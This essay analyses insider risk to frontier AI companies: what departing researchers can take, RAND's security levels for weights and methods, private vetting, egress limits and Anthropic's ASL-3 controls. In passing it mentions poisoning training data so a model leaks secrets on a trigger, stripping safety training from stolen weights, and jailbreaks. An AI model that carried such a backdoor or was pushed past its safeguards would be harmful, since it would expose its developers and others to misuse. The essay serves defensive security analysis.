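# Researcher mobility and insider risk in protecting frontier model weights

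## What a researcher can take out of an AI company

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google spend very large sums on frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable systems of their day, and try to prevent their theft. Outside hackers are a danger, but so are staff, who already have the passwords and know where everything is. Staff also take useful knowledge with them when they change jobs, such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and some tell governments things a company would rather keep quiet. Rules that try to prevent theft by keeping staff from leaving would also restrict this sharing of information.

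How much such rules could achieve depends on what a researcher can take. An AI company has two assets worth stealing, its models and its methods, and they leave the company by quite different routes.

### Weights and methods

A language model is a very long list of numbers. Training starts with more or less random numbers and adjusts them repeatedly using huge amounts of text. The final numbers are the model weights, and nearly everything the company paid for ends up in them. The US research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

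Running a finished model is cheap by comparison. RAND estimated that GPT-4 cost under half a cent per thousand tokens to run (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief who has the weights needs only chips and the architecture, the layout that determines how the numbers combine, and might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. The thief can then use the model without doing any research first, and the company cannot monitor or cut off that use as it can for customers who reach the model through its servers. In *Security*, a talk on guarding data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said a thief can also remove the safety training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests.

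Nobody can recall a file once it has leaked. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one leading model had already leaked, and perhaps a second, citing press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

The methods are harder to define. A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines algorithmic insights as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some concern training, such as the transformer, the architecture behind most of today's language models. Others are applied after the main training run. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, uses people's comparisons of a model's answers to push it towards the kind they prefer. Others make a finished model cheaper to run or get better answers out of it, and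 one of the best known is a prompt that asks the model to think step by step. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months.

Insights vary greatly in size. A complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too many for anyone to memorize. The transformer's attention mechanism is compact, though, and experts at a RAND workshop in 2025 said that an idea of that kind could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to guard. Weight files are so large that a company has some chance of noticing when someone copies them out, but an insight that can be explained in two sentences lacks that protection.

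A stolen insight is also less immediately useful than a stolen model. The recipient needs computing power, data and good engineers to act on it, and a thief who lacks them can only sell it on. A recipient who has them can use the insight repeatedly. If a rival had learned RLHF before its inventors published it, the rival would have gained no model, but it could have improved every model it trained afterwards. Negative results are also valuable. The $5.6 million cost that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for the final training run of one of its models excluded earlier research and test experiments. A researcher who remembers which experiments failed can save a new employer some of that earlier spending.

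Weights and methods overlap a little as assets, because anyone who studies stolen weights may learn some of the methods behind them. For the most part, though, a researcher takes weights as files, but can take methods either as files or in memory.

### Before, during and after departure

An insider is any employee, contractor or visitor with authorised access who leaks or steals, whether deliberately, under pressure or through carelessness. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines the term more broadly to cover any person who "has or had" access or knowledge. Including past access matters because the risk changes when an employee leaves.

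While people have access, which can be for years, they can take anything their job lets them reach. Copying files may even be part of the job. A lot of theft happens in the few days around departure, and a chapter of the guide by Carnegie Mellon University's CERT insider-threat team, on InformIT, explains why. The team had expected insiders to steal intellectual property for money, but very few sold it. Most wanted it for a new job, a business of their own, or a foreign government or organisation.

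The best-known numbers on when insiders steal come from the same university. *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, McIntire and colleagues, 2013) used cases that had gone through US courts. In 48 cases of theft, more than half of the insiders took at least some of the material within 30 days of leaving. For 26 cases with exact dates, the team fitted a curve to the gaps between the last known theft and the last day at work, then ran 1,000 simulations from it. In the simulations, an average of 70 percent of last thefts fell within the final 60 days, and slightly more than 30 percent within the final three weeks.

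That is a decent but limited argument for checking the logs of people who resign. The curve fitted the data poorly, as the team acknowledged. More importantly, they included only cases in which the insider left before anyone discovered the theft. This excluded employees who copied files for years and stayed, as well as those caught while still employed. The 70 percent figure therefore describes only when departing thieves steal, not how many thieves depart. The method also assumes that the employer knows in advance that someone is leaving, and the team expected it to work less well for people who are fired or forced out. CISA added guidance on adverse employee separations in September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*.

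Once a company has closed a departing researcher's accounts and collected their laptop, the researcher can take information out only in memory. Every theft in the Carnegie Mellon sample left technical traces that an employer could have reviewed, but information carried in memory leaves none. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that former employees may not recognise that something they know is proprietary, which limits how well a confidentiality agreement can protect it.

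### Thieves, planted agents, coerced employees and careless talkers

Insiders who steal usually seem to join the company honestly and decide to steal later. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) cites a 2013 study in which 76 percent of insider cases were self-initiated, meaning people saw a chance to exploit access they already had. In the CERT data, scientists, engineers, programmers and salespeople are especially likely to take intellectual property. System administrators, who have the most access, are not the biggest threat.

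A planted agent joins in order to steal. Only 6 percent of the cases in the British study involved deliberate infiltration. I would not take much comfort from that, 

because the study could count only the agents whom somebody found, and it did not look at AI companies in particular. A capable state can train its own people for years and help them become strong candidates for sensitive roles. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe this as costly but highly effective.

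An outsider can coerce an employee by persuading them to do a minor favour that breaks the rules, then revealing that it was a serious breach and threatening to report it unless they do more. Harsher versions involve threats against relatives. NPSA tells employers to consider whether loyalty to family or country could motivate or coerce staff with access. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) reports that outsiders recruited or induced 14.0 percent of the malicious insiders in its data, and competitors 2.4 percent. These figures are a rough ceiling on how common coercion is, because they include people who took bribes willingly.

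Researchers can give away secrets without meaning to. Intelligence officers use a technique called elicitation, steering a friendly conversation so that the other person reveals something useful without noticing. AI researchers make good targets because their field values open discussion and the line between a publishable result and a trade secret is often unclear. Participants in the RAND workshop ranked human intelligence, the gathering of secrets through people, as their highest-priority threat, and casual conversation was one of their main examples. Conversation can reveal a method but not a weight file, although a careless employee can still expose the weights by leaving a password where a thief will find it.

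### Where people go

Researcher mobility includes changing jobs, moving between countries, and the talks and publications that go with these moves. Its benefits and harms depend heavily on where the researcher goes.

A researcher who joins a rival lab can bring a better safety test or a stricter release procedure, and the new employer may adopt in weeks what would have taken it far longer to develop. The researcher probably also knows something about how the old employer trains its models, so the rival's models may get stronger too. Whether society loses when general improvements spread this way is highly contested, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

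A researcher who moves to a government institute or an independent evaluator can tell its staff how the labs work in practice and which tests are easy to pass. The commercial harm is small, because these organizations do not usually train frontier models. But the move also puts company secrets in one more place, where other staff could leak them.

Researchers who move abroad can spread safety expertise to countries that have little of it, and researchers who moved to the United States have built much of its AI industry. Thiergart says that US labs have an extremely high proportion of foreign technical staff, some of them perhaps irreplaceable. The harm a researcher can do by taking knowledge abroad depends on what the destination country already has. A training recipe is much more useful to a rival state that has engineers but too few chips than to a country with neither, because better methods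 make up for some of the missing hardware.

Conferences and publications spread knowledge without anyone changing jobs. They let other researchers check, correct and build on results, which is how RLHF came into general use. The risk of leaks comes mostly from informal conversations at conferences, such as questions after a poster session or talk at a reception, where people are less guarded than at work.

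### A simple account of a move

These considerations fit into one line:

net value of a move = B − (p × F) − M

B is the benefit of what the person spreads, p is the probability that they take files, F is the harm those files would do, and M is the expected harm from what they remember. Multiplying p by F follows the usual approach to risk. NPSA, for example, defines insider risk as the likelihood of harm together with its impact. Memory has no separate probability because everyone who leaves remembers something, and M already allows for the chance that they never use it. The same idea can add to both B and M. RLHF makes a model easier to control and also more useful, so a researcher who carried it to a rival would have increased both.

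Different controls affect different terms. An egress limit, a cap on how fast data can leave a secured network, lowers p for weights but does not change M. Reviewing a departing employee's logs also lowers p, but only for thefts within the period reviewed. A security clearance, a government's decision, after an investigation, that a person may see classified information, lowers p by screening out some planted agents and some people vulnerable to pressure.

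Compartmentalization limits each person to the information their work needs. It lowers both F and M, because people cannot copy or remember what they never saw. It can lower B for the same reason, and Thiergart argues that the extreme form common in US insider-threat programmes would reduce AI labs' productivity too much. A non-compete clause, a contract term that bars a departing employee from working for a competitor for some time, lowers M by giving the person's knowledge time to become outdated. How well that works depends on the method, since some methods give an advantage for weeks and others for years. The clause also delays any good the person would have done at the new job.

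A researcher can steal from an AI company without leaving it, so the fair comparison is between the risk of a move and the risk of the same person staying.

Suppose a safety researcher wants to join a government institute. Using made-up numbers in arbitrary units, let B be 10, F be 500, p be 1 percent and M be 2. The move is worth B − pF − M = 10 − 5 − 2 = 3. If the company could block the move, B and M would both fall to zero, but the researcher would keep their access and have, say, a 0.6 percent chance of copying the files anyway. The expected loss would be 3, making blocking the move 6 units worse than allowing it. If the company instead adds copying controls that cut both chances tenfold, the move is worth 7.5 and blocking it is worth −0.3.

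If the researcher moves to a rival lab instead, with B at 4, M at 6 and the same copying controls, the move is worth 4 − 0.5 − 6 = −2.5, against −0.3 for blocking it. Blocking would still be better if the controls were perfect, because M, the harm from what the researcher remembers, is larger than B. The comparison is somewhat biased toward blocking, since it assumes that a researcher who stays never talks too freely at a conference and that being refused a move does not make anyone more likely to steal. The effect of a refusal may be small, as only 4.6 percent of the malicious insiders in the 2017 Carnegie Mellon University data showed signs of being disgruntled.

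## RAND's security levels for model weights and for methods

How well a security control works depends on who is trying to get past it. A limit on copying might stop a resentful engineer but do little against an intelligence service with years to prepare. RAND's two reports, one on weights and one on methods, match five classes of attacker with five levels of protection. A company can use these scales to state which attackers it expects to stop, and a government can use them to judge whether that is enough. The scales also show when protecting a secret starts to restrict where researchers travel, publish and work.

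### The 2024 scale for weights

For its 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND interviewed 32 people, mostly government security specialists, security experts from industry, and senior staff at frontier AI companies. Only two specialized in insider threats. From the interviews and published cases, the team compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights, ranging from guessing passwords to bribery, extortion and, at the extreme, a military takeover of the building. The team looked for real-world examples of each attack and relied on expert opinion where it found none.

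It then sorted attackers into five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), according to the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
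| OC3 | Criminal syndicate, industrial spy or insider | Ten | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | State agency on a routine operation | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The figures for OC3 describe an outside group. An insider usually has far less money and expertise but already has access. RAND grouped the two because defending robustly against either takes a similar level of investment, though some of the measures differ.

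Experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company with only basic security. RAND generally assigned a defence to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it prevents. A company at level 3 should therefore be able to stop most OC3 attackers, and each level includes all the defences of the levels below it. The 2026 report named the weight security levels WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish them from its own scale for methods.

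RAND's security levels for model weights address insiders fairly late. At WSL2, a company keeps weights on servers and off laptops, and logs sensitive interactions with them. RAND left insiders out of the threat model at this level, but called them one of the biggest risks for a system that stops there. At WSL3, the company starts an insider-threat programme, gives fewer people access to the weights, and has those people work through software that makes the weights hard to copy. At WSL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave. Most of these controls protect the weight file and the machines around it, and AI companies have adopted some of them.

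RAND deliberately left methods out of its 2024 report. A model's architecture is much smaller than its weights and more people need to know it, so it can easily leave "in the mind of an engineer", as RAND put it. The 2026 report addresses the harder problem of protecting methods.

### What a better method is worth

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their report on algorithmic insights on 20 July 2026. They argue for protecting methods largely because methods improve so fast. If the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, the same hardware becomes 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, times as effective over a year, which they round to three. The computing used to train frontier models has also grown about fivefold a year, so effective computing, which combines the two, has grown more than tenfold a year.

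By the same average, a method that lets a company do the same work with 1/g of the computing is worth about 8 × log₂(g) months of progress. Halving the computing is worth eight months, and cutting it by 10 percent a little over one. This is a rough guide, since the average describes past progress and doesn't predict how long a particular method will stay secret. It suggests that a rival would gain little time from most single methods but much more from a researcher who knows a dozen.

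Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use DeepSeek to illustrate how good methods can make up for scarce hardware. Its models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training with roughly a tenth of the computing power and budget. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because analysts the team cites put DeepSeek's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The team does not claim that DeepSeek stole its methods, so the example shows the value of good methods but not how much a thief would gain.

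### Six new ways to lose a method

The 2026 team adapted the 2024 procedure. Twenty experts took part, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing. Two weeks before the workshop, participants received worksheets asking whether each attack was feasible for each class of attacker and how well defences would work. The team combined the yes-or-no ratings for each question into a five-point score, then subtracted one score from the other to find security levels that were too weak or too strong. It also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and collected comments on a draft, including from attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

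The resulting list has 44 attack vectors. The team counts 38 as inherited from the weights report and six as new, but the inherited vectors do not exactly match the earlier 38. For instance, the new list has no separate entry for guessing passwords, and the team counts seduction as inherited although the 2024 list has no entry for it.

Three of the six new vectors involve watching or listening: surveillance from outside a building, hidden devices inside it, and looking over someone's shoulder. Any of them could reveal a diagram on a whiteboard, but none would get a thief a file of several terabytes. In experiments at 46 companies in 2016, testers who tried to read sensitive information off screens and desks succeeded in 91 percent of attempts. A fourth vector is poisoning a model's training data so that the model leaks secrets when given a trigger. The other two are former employees and elicitation,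 which can happen on technical forums and in chat groups as well as at conferences.

The panel judged that even an OC1 attacker, an amateur with a few days and $1,000, could feasibly exploit former employees, which is the finding most relevant to researcher mobility. Asking a former employee about their past work takes no technical skill. The panel judged the same of exposed passwords, badly configured systems, social engineering (tricking staff into helping) and tampered software packages. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute all of these mainly to human and process failures on the company's side.

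However, "feasible" has a limited meaning here. The 2024 procedure counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the thief, even if the thief doesn't get everything, and it assumes the victim has only basic security. The rating does not measure how often former employees leak or how much a typical leak gives away. The team's only example is a 2025 indictment of a man who had worked for a large US technology company, uploaded proprietary information and left to start his own firm. A company could have found that upload in its logs, so the case provides little evidence about what people carry in memory.

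The defences also start at a higher level than the rating implies. Under the 2024 rule, defences against attacks that amateurs can carry out belong at the first level. But at the first insight level, the only measure that still binds people after they leave is a non-disclosure agreement. Proper exit procedures start at the second level.

### What staff would have to accept at each level

The insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the five attacker classes, as the weight levels do. Each adds measures for methods to the weight level with the same number. A company can still aim for different levels, such as WSL4 for weights and ISL2 for methods, if it thinks thieves are more likely to go after its weights.

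Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented company. Its training team has developed a recipe that needs far less computing than competitors' recipes. Dr. Chen, who works on training data, wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data.

**ISL1** changes little for staff beyond an NDA that explicitly covers methods. The company otherwise relies on ordinary IT security. Dr. Chen, like any employee, can open the training team's repository and read the whole recipe.

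**ISL2** introduces need-to-know sharing. If Dr. Chen needs part of the training recipe, her manager asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary of that part. No software enforces this, so it depends on managers' judgment. If she later joins a rival, she can take the summary but not the recipe, which she has never seen.

Departures also become more formal. The company promptly cancels the departing employee's access, collects their devices and storage, confirms that they have returned or deleted any company data in personal accounts, and reminds them of their continuing obligations. Staff learn how adversaries might approach them, and can report security concerns, including abuses by insiders, without fear of reprisal. This whistleblower protection is narrow, since it does not mention employees who want to warn a regulator that a model is dangerous.

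**ISL3** is the first level meant to stop insiders. The company runs background checks on new hires in sensitive roles. Monitoring software tracks each person's normal behaviour and flags changes, such as someone suddenly opening far more data than usual. Security staff randomly check desks and devices. Nobody can use a personal laptop for AI research, and using a USB drive requires a special exception.

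The company also divides its methods into formal compartments, each with its own NDA and a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents. A researcher from the recipe's compartment writes Dr. Chen a summary that leaves out the techniques themselves and sends it through a logged channel. The system raises an alert because it has never recorded a transfer between these two compartments. Someone who requested material from many compartments would quickly stand out, which would help catch a spy but would presumably also flag a researcher who is merely curious.

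At **ISL4**, staff with access to sensitive methods need approval for travel, especially to high-risk destinations. Those with the most sensitive access must disclose every relationship that could create a conflict of interest or expose them to coercion. The company reviews papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might touch on sensitive areas. Remote work is allowed only from a few approved locations, which rules out hotels and shared offices.

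Monitoring also becomes much more intrusive. A security team can compare building-entry logs, travel, unusual meetings and the content of people's communications. Guards may search bags and clothing at the exit. Some staff must take holidays or rotate jobs so that whoever covers for them might notice something wrong. The company also distributes slightly altered versions of its documents to trace a leak to the person or group that received that version. Dr. Chen's summary now needs approval from two people and carries a marker unique to her copy.

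**ISL5** is the first level at which the company restricts methods to people cleared under a single country's vetting system or an equivalent process. This rules out routine sharing with foreign-national staff. Many technical staff at US labs are foreign, so the restriction could cut off some of the people who developed the methods. Staff cannot work remotely on protected methods or discuss them outside approved areas, even in private conversation. The company may forbid some trips and might require people to live on or next to the site.

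Nobody can work in two of the most sensitive compartments at once. Moving between them requires a formal review and sometimes a cooling-off period. Dr. Chen no longer knows who works on the recipe. Administrators who are not cleared for the recipe's technical content forward her request, two researchers write the summary, and a security officer checks it. The summary then travels to her side on a storage device under a two-person rule. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that this separation is particularly hard for AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

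### Where limits on movement begin

Limits on the flow of knowledge inside a company begin at ISL2, while substantial limits on researchers' movement outside it begin at ISL4, with the rules on travel, publications and remote work. ISL4 is meant to stop state intelligence agencies, so a company worried only about criminals and disgruntled employees could choose a lower level. No insight level includes a non-compete clause or any other measure that stops someone from resigning and joining a competitor. Once people have left, the main protection is the agreements they signed.

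Protecting methods leads to restrictions on people sooner than protecting weights does, because a company cannot keep methods in one place. From WSL2 onwards the weights stay on servers, so a researcher can travel or work remotely without carrying them. But the researcher remembers the training methods, which may also be in code on a laptop, old chat messages and a half-finished presentation.

The methods scale introduces exit procedures and need-to-know sharing at ISL2, while the weight scale does not cover insiders until WSL3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict more with productivity at ISL4 and ISL5 than at the corresponding weight levels, because protecting conversations and documents restricts more of the working day than protecting a file.

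Compartments reduce how much a company loses when one person leaves, but each compartment must include everyone who has to work together on its contents. Dr. Chen knows less from ISL2 onwards, but the members of the training team know as much as before because they need the recipe to do their jobs. If one of them moves to a rival, the rival may get the whole recipe.

AI tools can also undermine compartments. A coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may suggest code from a repository that its user has no permission to open. At ISL4, developers working on sensitive methods cannot use outside cloud-based assistants. That prevents leaks to the vendor, but an internal assistant with overly broad access could still leak code between compartments.

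### Disagreement over the cost

The experts largely agreed on ISL1 and ISL2, which consist mostly of good practice that many AI companies may already follow. They also agreed that protecting methods requires compartmentalizing information. They disagreed about expensive physical measures such as shielded rooms. Some participants from traditional cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the money, while most from intelligence agencies considered them essential against states.

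The sharpest disagreement was over whether the benefits of strong security justified the lost productivity in a particular company, which depends largely on how valuable the company's methods are. Both sides generally accepted that there was a security need and that strong security would be very disruptive.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which methods companies should protect or share, because the answer depends on matters outside their study, such as how much harm a method could enable, how soon someone else would discover it, and how fast AI ought to progress. They list properties that a company can consider, including how many people need to know a method, whether outsiders can infer it from a model's behaviour, and how long it will remain valuable. They do not assign particular controls to particular kinds of method, because the same training recipe may exist as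 code, as a document and in someone's memory, and each form can leak differently.

Security researchers can reasonably leave these choices to others, but companies are poorly placed to make them alone. A company gains from keeping a method secret even when everyone else would be better off if it spread, as with a technique that makes models easier to control. It may also spend too little on protecting a method whose theft would mostly harm other people. RAND made a similar point about weights in 2024, arguing that one security team's unusual view of the risks could have consequences far beyond its company. In the simple account of a move as B − (p × F) − M, the insight levels are designed to lower p, F and M, but they don't measure B, the good that a departing researcher might do elsewhere.

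The panel's size and make-up are another reason for caution. Of the twenty participants, only one had expertise in AI research and one in AI safety. Four were experts in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in human-intelligence attacks. Specialists in recruiting and deceiving insiders may well be right about how easy it is, but researchers who would have to live under the restrictions had little say. The published report also omits the full feasibility scores. It refers readers to an appendix for them, but that appendix is about compartments, so nobody outside the team can check how divided the panel was on former employees. The worksheets and workshop date from May 2025, fourteen months before publication, and RAND had warned in 2024 that the feasibility of some attacks could change substantially.

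The larger group interviewed for the 2024 report also saw insiders as a significant risk, which adds some support. But their opinions varied much more on human-intelligence attacks than on hacking, and they agreed less about strong attackers than about weak ones. The case for good exit procedures and need-to-know sharing therefore looks fairly solid, while the case for travel bans and on-site housing depends on more disputed judgments about what states would do. Secrecy may explain part of the disagreement, since many of the national security experts in 2024 said that most of the major state attacks they knew about had never become public.

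### The SL5 Task Force and private vetting

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn level 5, the top of RAND's scale, into detailed requirements. The team wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. Thiergart put the group's size at about 40 people in May 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* counts more than 50 participants, and the technical track alone had 100 by the March 2026 draft. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Thiergart's team is also building prototypes of level 5 data centres with frontier labs, according to MATS, a research training programme.

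The draft covers the most capable models, and research and software that would help an adversary build comparable ones. It assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. Even at SenL-1, staff complete a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long questionnaire the US government uses for security clearances. The company checks the answers against sources that a private employer can lawfully use. For SenL-4 and SenL-5, it also interviews the person and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, and also when someone moves to a more sensitive job or monitoring raises a concern.

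Staff take on more obligations as their sensitivity level rises. From SenL-3 they must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and from SenL-4 they must notify the company when they travel. At SenL-5 they also accept restrictions after they leave, which go beyond anything in RAND's insight levels. The draft leaves the details to a separate document, so the effect on job moves is hard to judge. "Post-employment restrictions" would cover both a two-year ban on discussing secrets and a two-year ban on working for any competitor, but only the second would keep a researcher from taking safety knowledge to another lab.

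The rules for physical access are even stricter. Only people at SenL-5 may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including staff at SenL-4, needs continuous supervision.

Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest feasible private version of government clearance, but they leave open whether it is strong enough. An employer cannot search intelligence files, and a state that has trained a candidate for years can presumably also prepare a convincing personal history. Repeated screening is probably better at spotting changes, such as new debts, than at exposing someone who lied from the start. The group also has not settled on an equivalent standard for non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices, and it is unsure how much monitoring California and Illinois law allows.

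The draft requires two people to authorise critical operations on the most capable models, partly because private vetting is limited. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must be a SenL-5 custodian. This gives weights some protection even if the company hires a spy. It does much less to protect methods, because employees can remember them without anyone's authorisation.

Several proposals call for government help. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who co-wrote both RAND reports, proposes a national programme to make level 5 available in case it becomes strategically important. Personnel security is one of five needs the programme would address. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that a government AI Security Center could give companies unclassified information about how foreign states target lab staff. It also recommends that vetting cover finances, foreign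 contacts, criminal history, substance use, employment history and social media behaviour.

Foreign contacts are a weak signal of insider risk in a field with so many international researchers. In a hypothetical example, a company screens 1,000 applicants, two of whom are planted agents. If the check catches half of the agents and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else, it will flag one agent and about 50 honest people. Rejecting everyone flagged would turn away those 50 to keep out one agent, and the second agent would still get in. A flag is therefore a better reason for a longer interview than for a rejection.

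## How AI companies limit the copying of weights

Anthropic has published a fairly detailed account of how it protects its weights, including several of the controls on RAND's scale. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter standard of protection than it had used for any earlier model.

Anthropic designed its AI Safety Level 3 standard for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that Claude Opus 4 could provide such help, but it could not rule it out. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), weapons work would take a long series of exchanges with a model, and someone who stole the weights could carry these out unmonitored. The company added more than 100 security controls intended to protect the weights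 against most attackers.

### How an egress limit works

Anthropic described most of these controls as established good practice but called its egress limit more experimental. Frontier model weights are so large that, unlike a password, they take a long time to copy. The company can make this take even longer by limiting how fast data leaves its network.

To limit copying, a company keeps the weights in a secured part of its network and closes every route out except a few it controls. It then has to work out which data already leaves by those routes, and why. Anthropic said this exercise also made it better at detecting and responding to attacks in general.

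The company then caps how much data can leave each second. The cap has to leave room for legitimate traffic, but much of that is text, which takes up little space. At about four bytes a token, 1 MB is enough for 250,000 tokens. Monitoring software looks for unusual outflows and blocks them, ideally before the thief has the whole file.

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, or weights, and the company stores each in one byte. The file is then 1 terabyte, and the time to copy it is its size divided by the connection speed.

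| Outbound speed | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 GB per second | 17 minutes |
| 100 MB per second | 2.8 hours |
| 10 MB per second | 1.2 days |
| 1 MB per second | 11.6 days |

Theft is still possible at any of these speeds, but a lower cap gives the security team more time to react. The right cap therefore depends on how quickly the team works. If it needs a day to notice a leak and cut it off, the cap has to be below 10¹² bytes ÷ 86,400 seconds, or about 11.6 MB per second. If nobody would look at the alert until the end of a three-day weekend, the cap has to be below about 3.9 MB per second.

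The thief can also shrink the file before copying it. Storing each parameter in half a byte usually makes a model somewhat worse, but it would cut the copying time at 1 MB per second to 5.8 days. But Anthropic described its weights as "multi-terabyte" in its February 2026 risk report, so the file size in this example may be too small.

In 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to lower them until even an attacker who had already compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to copy the weights unnoticed. It has sensibly left the actual cap out of both reports, so outsiders cannot do the same calculation for Claude.

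### What gets past the limit

A connection capped at 1 MB per second can carry about 86 GB a day. A thief who sent out only 10 GB a day would stay well under the cap and have the whole terabyte after 100 days. An alarm that responds only to speed would probably miss this, so the company also needs to track the total data each person and destination has received over months. The delay still helps, since the stolen model may be out of date by the time the copy is complete.

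A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the file out of the building, and a terabyte fits on a portable drive. In May 2025 Thiergart said that some developers still kept weights on researchers' own hardware, including laptops, though she expected this to become less common. Anthropic already had layered security at its offices, and in October 2026 it added the physical security of data centres to its goals because it was building more of its own.

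Egress limits do almost nothing to protect methods. A training pipeline of 50,000 lines, at 40 bytes a line, is 2 MB. At a speed that would make copying the weights take eleven days, the pipeline could be copied in two seconds. A researcher who remembers the important parts does not need to transfer any files. The limit also would not stop someone from recording a meeting, which an OpenAI engineer is accused of having tried to do in 2026.

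### Approval by two people

The second main control limits who can access the weights. An Anthropic employee who needs access has to confirm their identity with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

Requiring a second person to approve access to the weights is a good defence against an outsider who has stolen one employee's account, because the outsider must also fool a colleague. A dishonest employee likewise needs an accomplice or a convincing excuse. But the approver does not necessarily see what happens after granting the request. An engineer who really needs the weights to repair a fault will get approval and could then misuse the access, so other controls have to address that risk.

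In February 2026, Anthropic published a list of ten security measures, some of which limit the copying of weights. Only company-managed devices can connect to systems holding weights. Technical restrictions prevent anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the secured area. Accounts with special privileges have to log in again every hour. The company also rejects sensitive operations that come from outside approved networks, even when the credentials are valid. The storage restriction would hinder a dishonest employee, but the network rule would mostly stop outsiders, because an employee can work from an approved location.

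Companies can instead let researchers work with a model through tools that don't give access to the weights file. A researcher comparing a model's answers before and after a change in training, for example, needs to run the model but not to copy it. The October 2024 entry in Anthropic's log of changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes a plan for tools of this kind, along with fake model weights to trap intruders.

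### The insiders whom Anthropic left out

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and what the company calls basic insiders, but not "sophisticated" insiders or state-sponsored attackers who target Anthropic specifically.

The term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because Anthropic defines it by access rather than skill. It covers anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. An engineer who can file an access request therefore counts as sophisticated even without hacking skills. A skilled hacker in the sales department who lacks such access is a basic insider. The two-person rule still applies to the engineer, but Anthropic does not claim that its protections are strong enough to stop such a person.

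Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, the month it activated the standard. Until then it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In the changelog to its policy, Anthropic explained that it was concerned about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that it thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its restrictions, than through theft. It thought employees did not add much to this risk because relatively few of them might be able to steal the weights.

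I don't find the last part of this convincing.

A single employee who stole the weights could post them online, giving many people a model without safeguards. The risk depends on how likely a single theft is and how far the file would spread, and knowing that few people could steal the weights doesn't establish either. Anthropic's argument is stronger for a thief who keeps the model private.

The policy has since changed considerably. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. It also sets a much more demanding standard for models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, under which even malicious employees with the highest level of access should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic says meeting this standard would probably require internal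 controls that apply to everyone, including the chief executive, and security roughly in line with RAND's level 4.

However, this standard is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting it alone. It argues that if careful developers stop to add protections while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still excluded sophisticated insiders and said that defending against them would take more investment in security than it had yet made. Some details have probably changed since then. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a commentary on the August risk report, incidents in cybersecurity tests led Anthropic to revise several parts of that report, including the appendix on weight security.

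The measures Anthropic promises for its own insiders are mostly surveillance. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems. This could catch someone who spends their last month collecting files, but it would be less useful against someone whose theft looks like their normal work.

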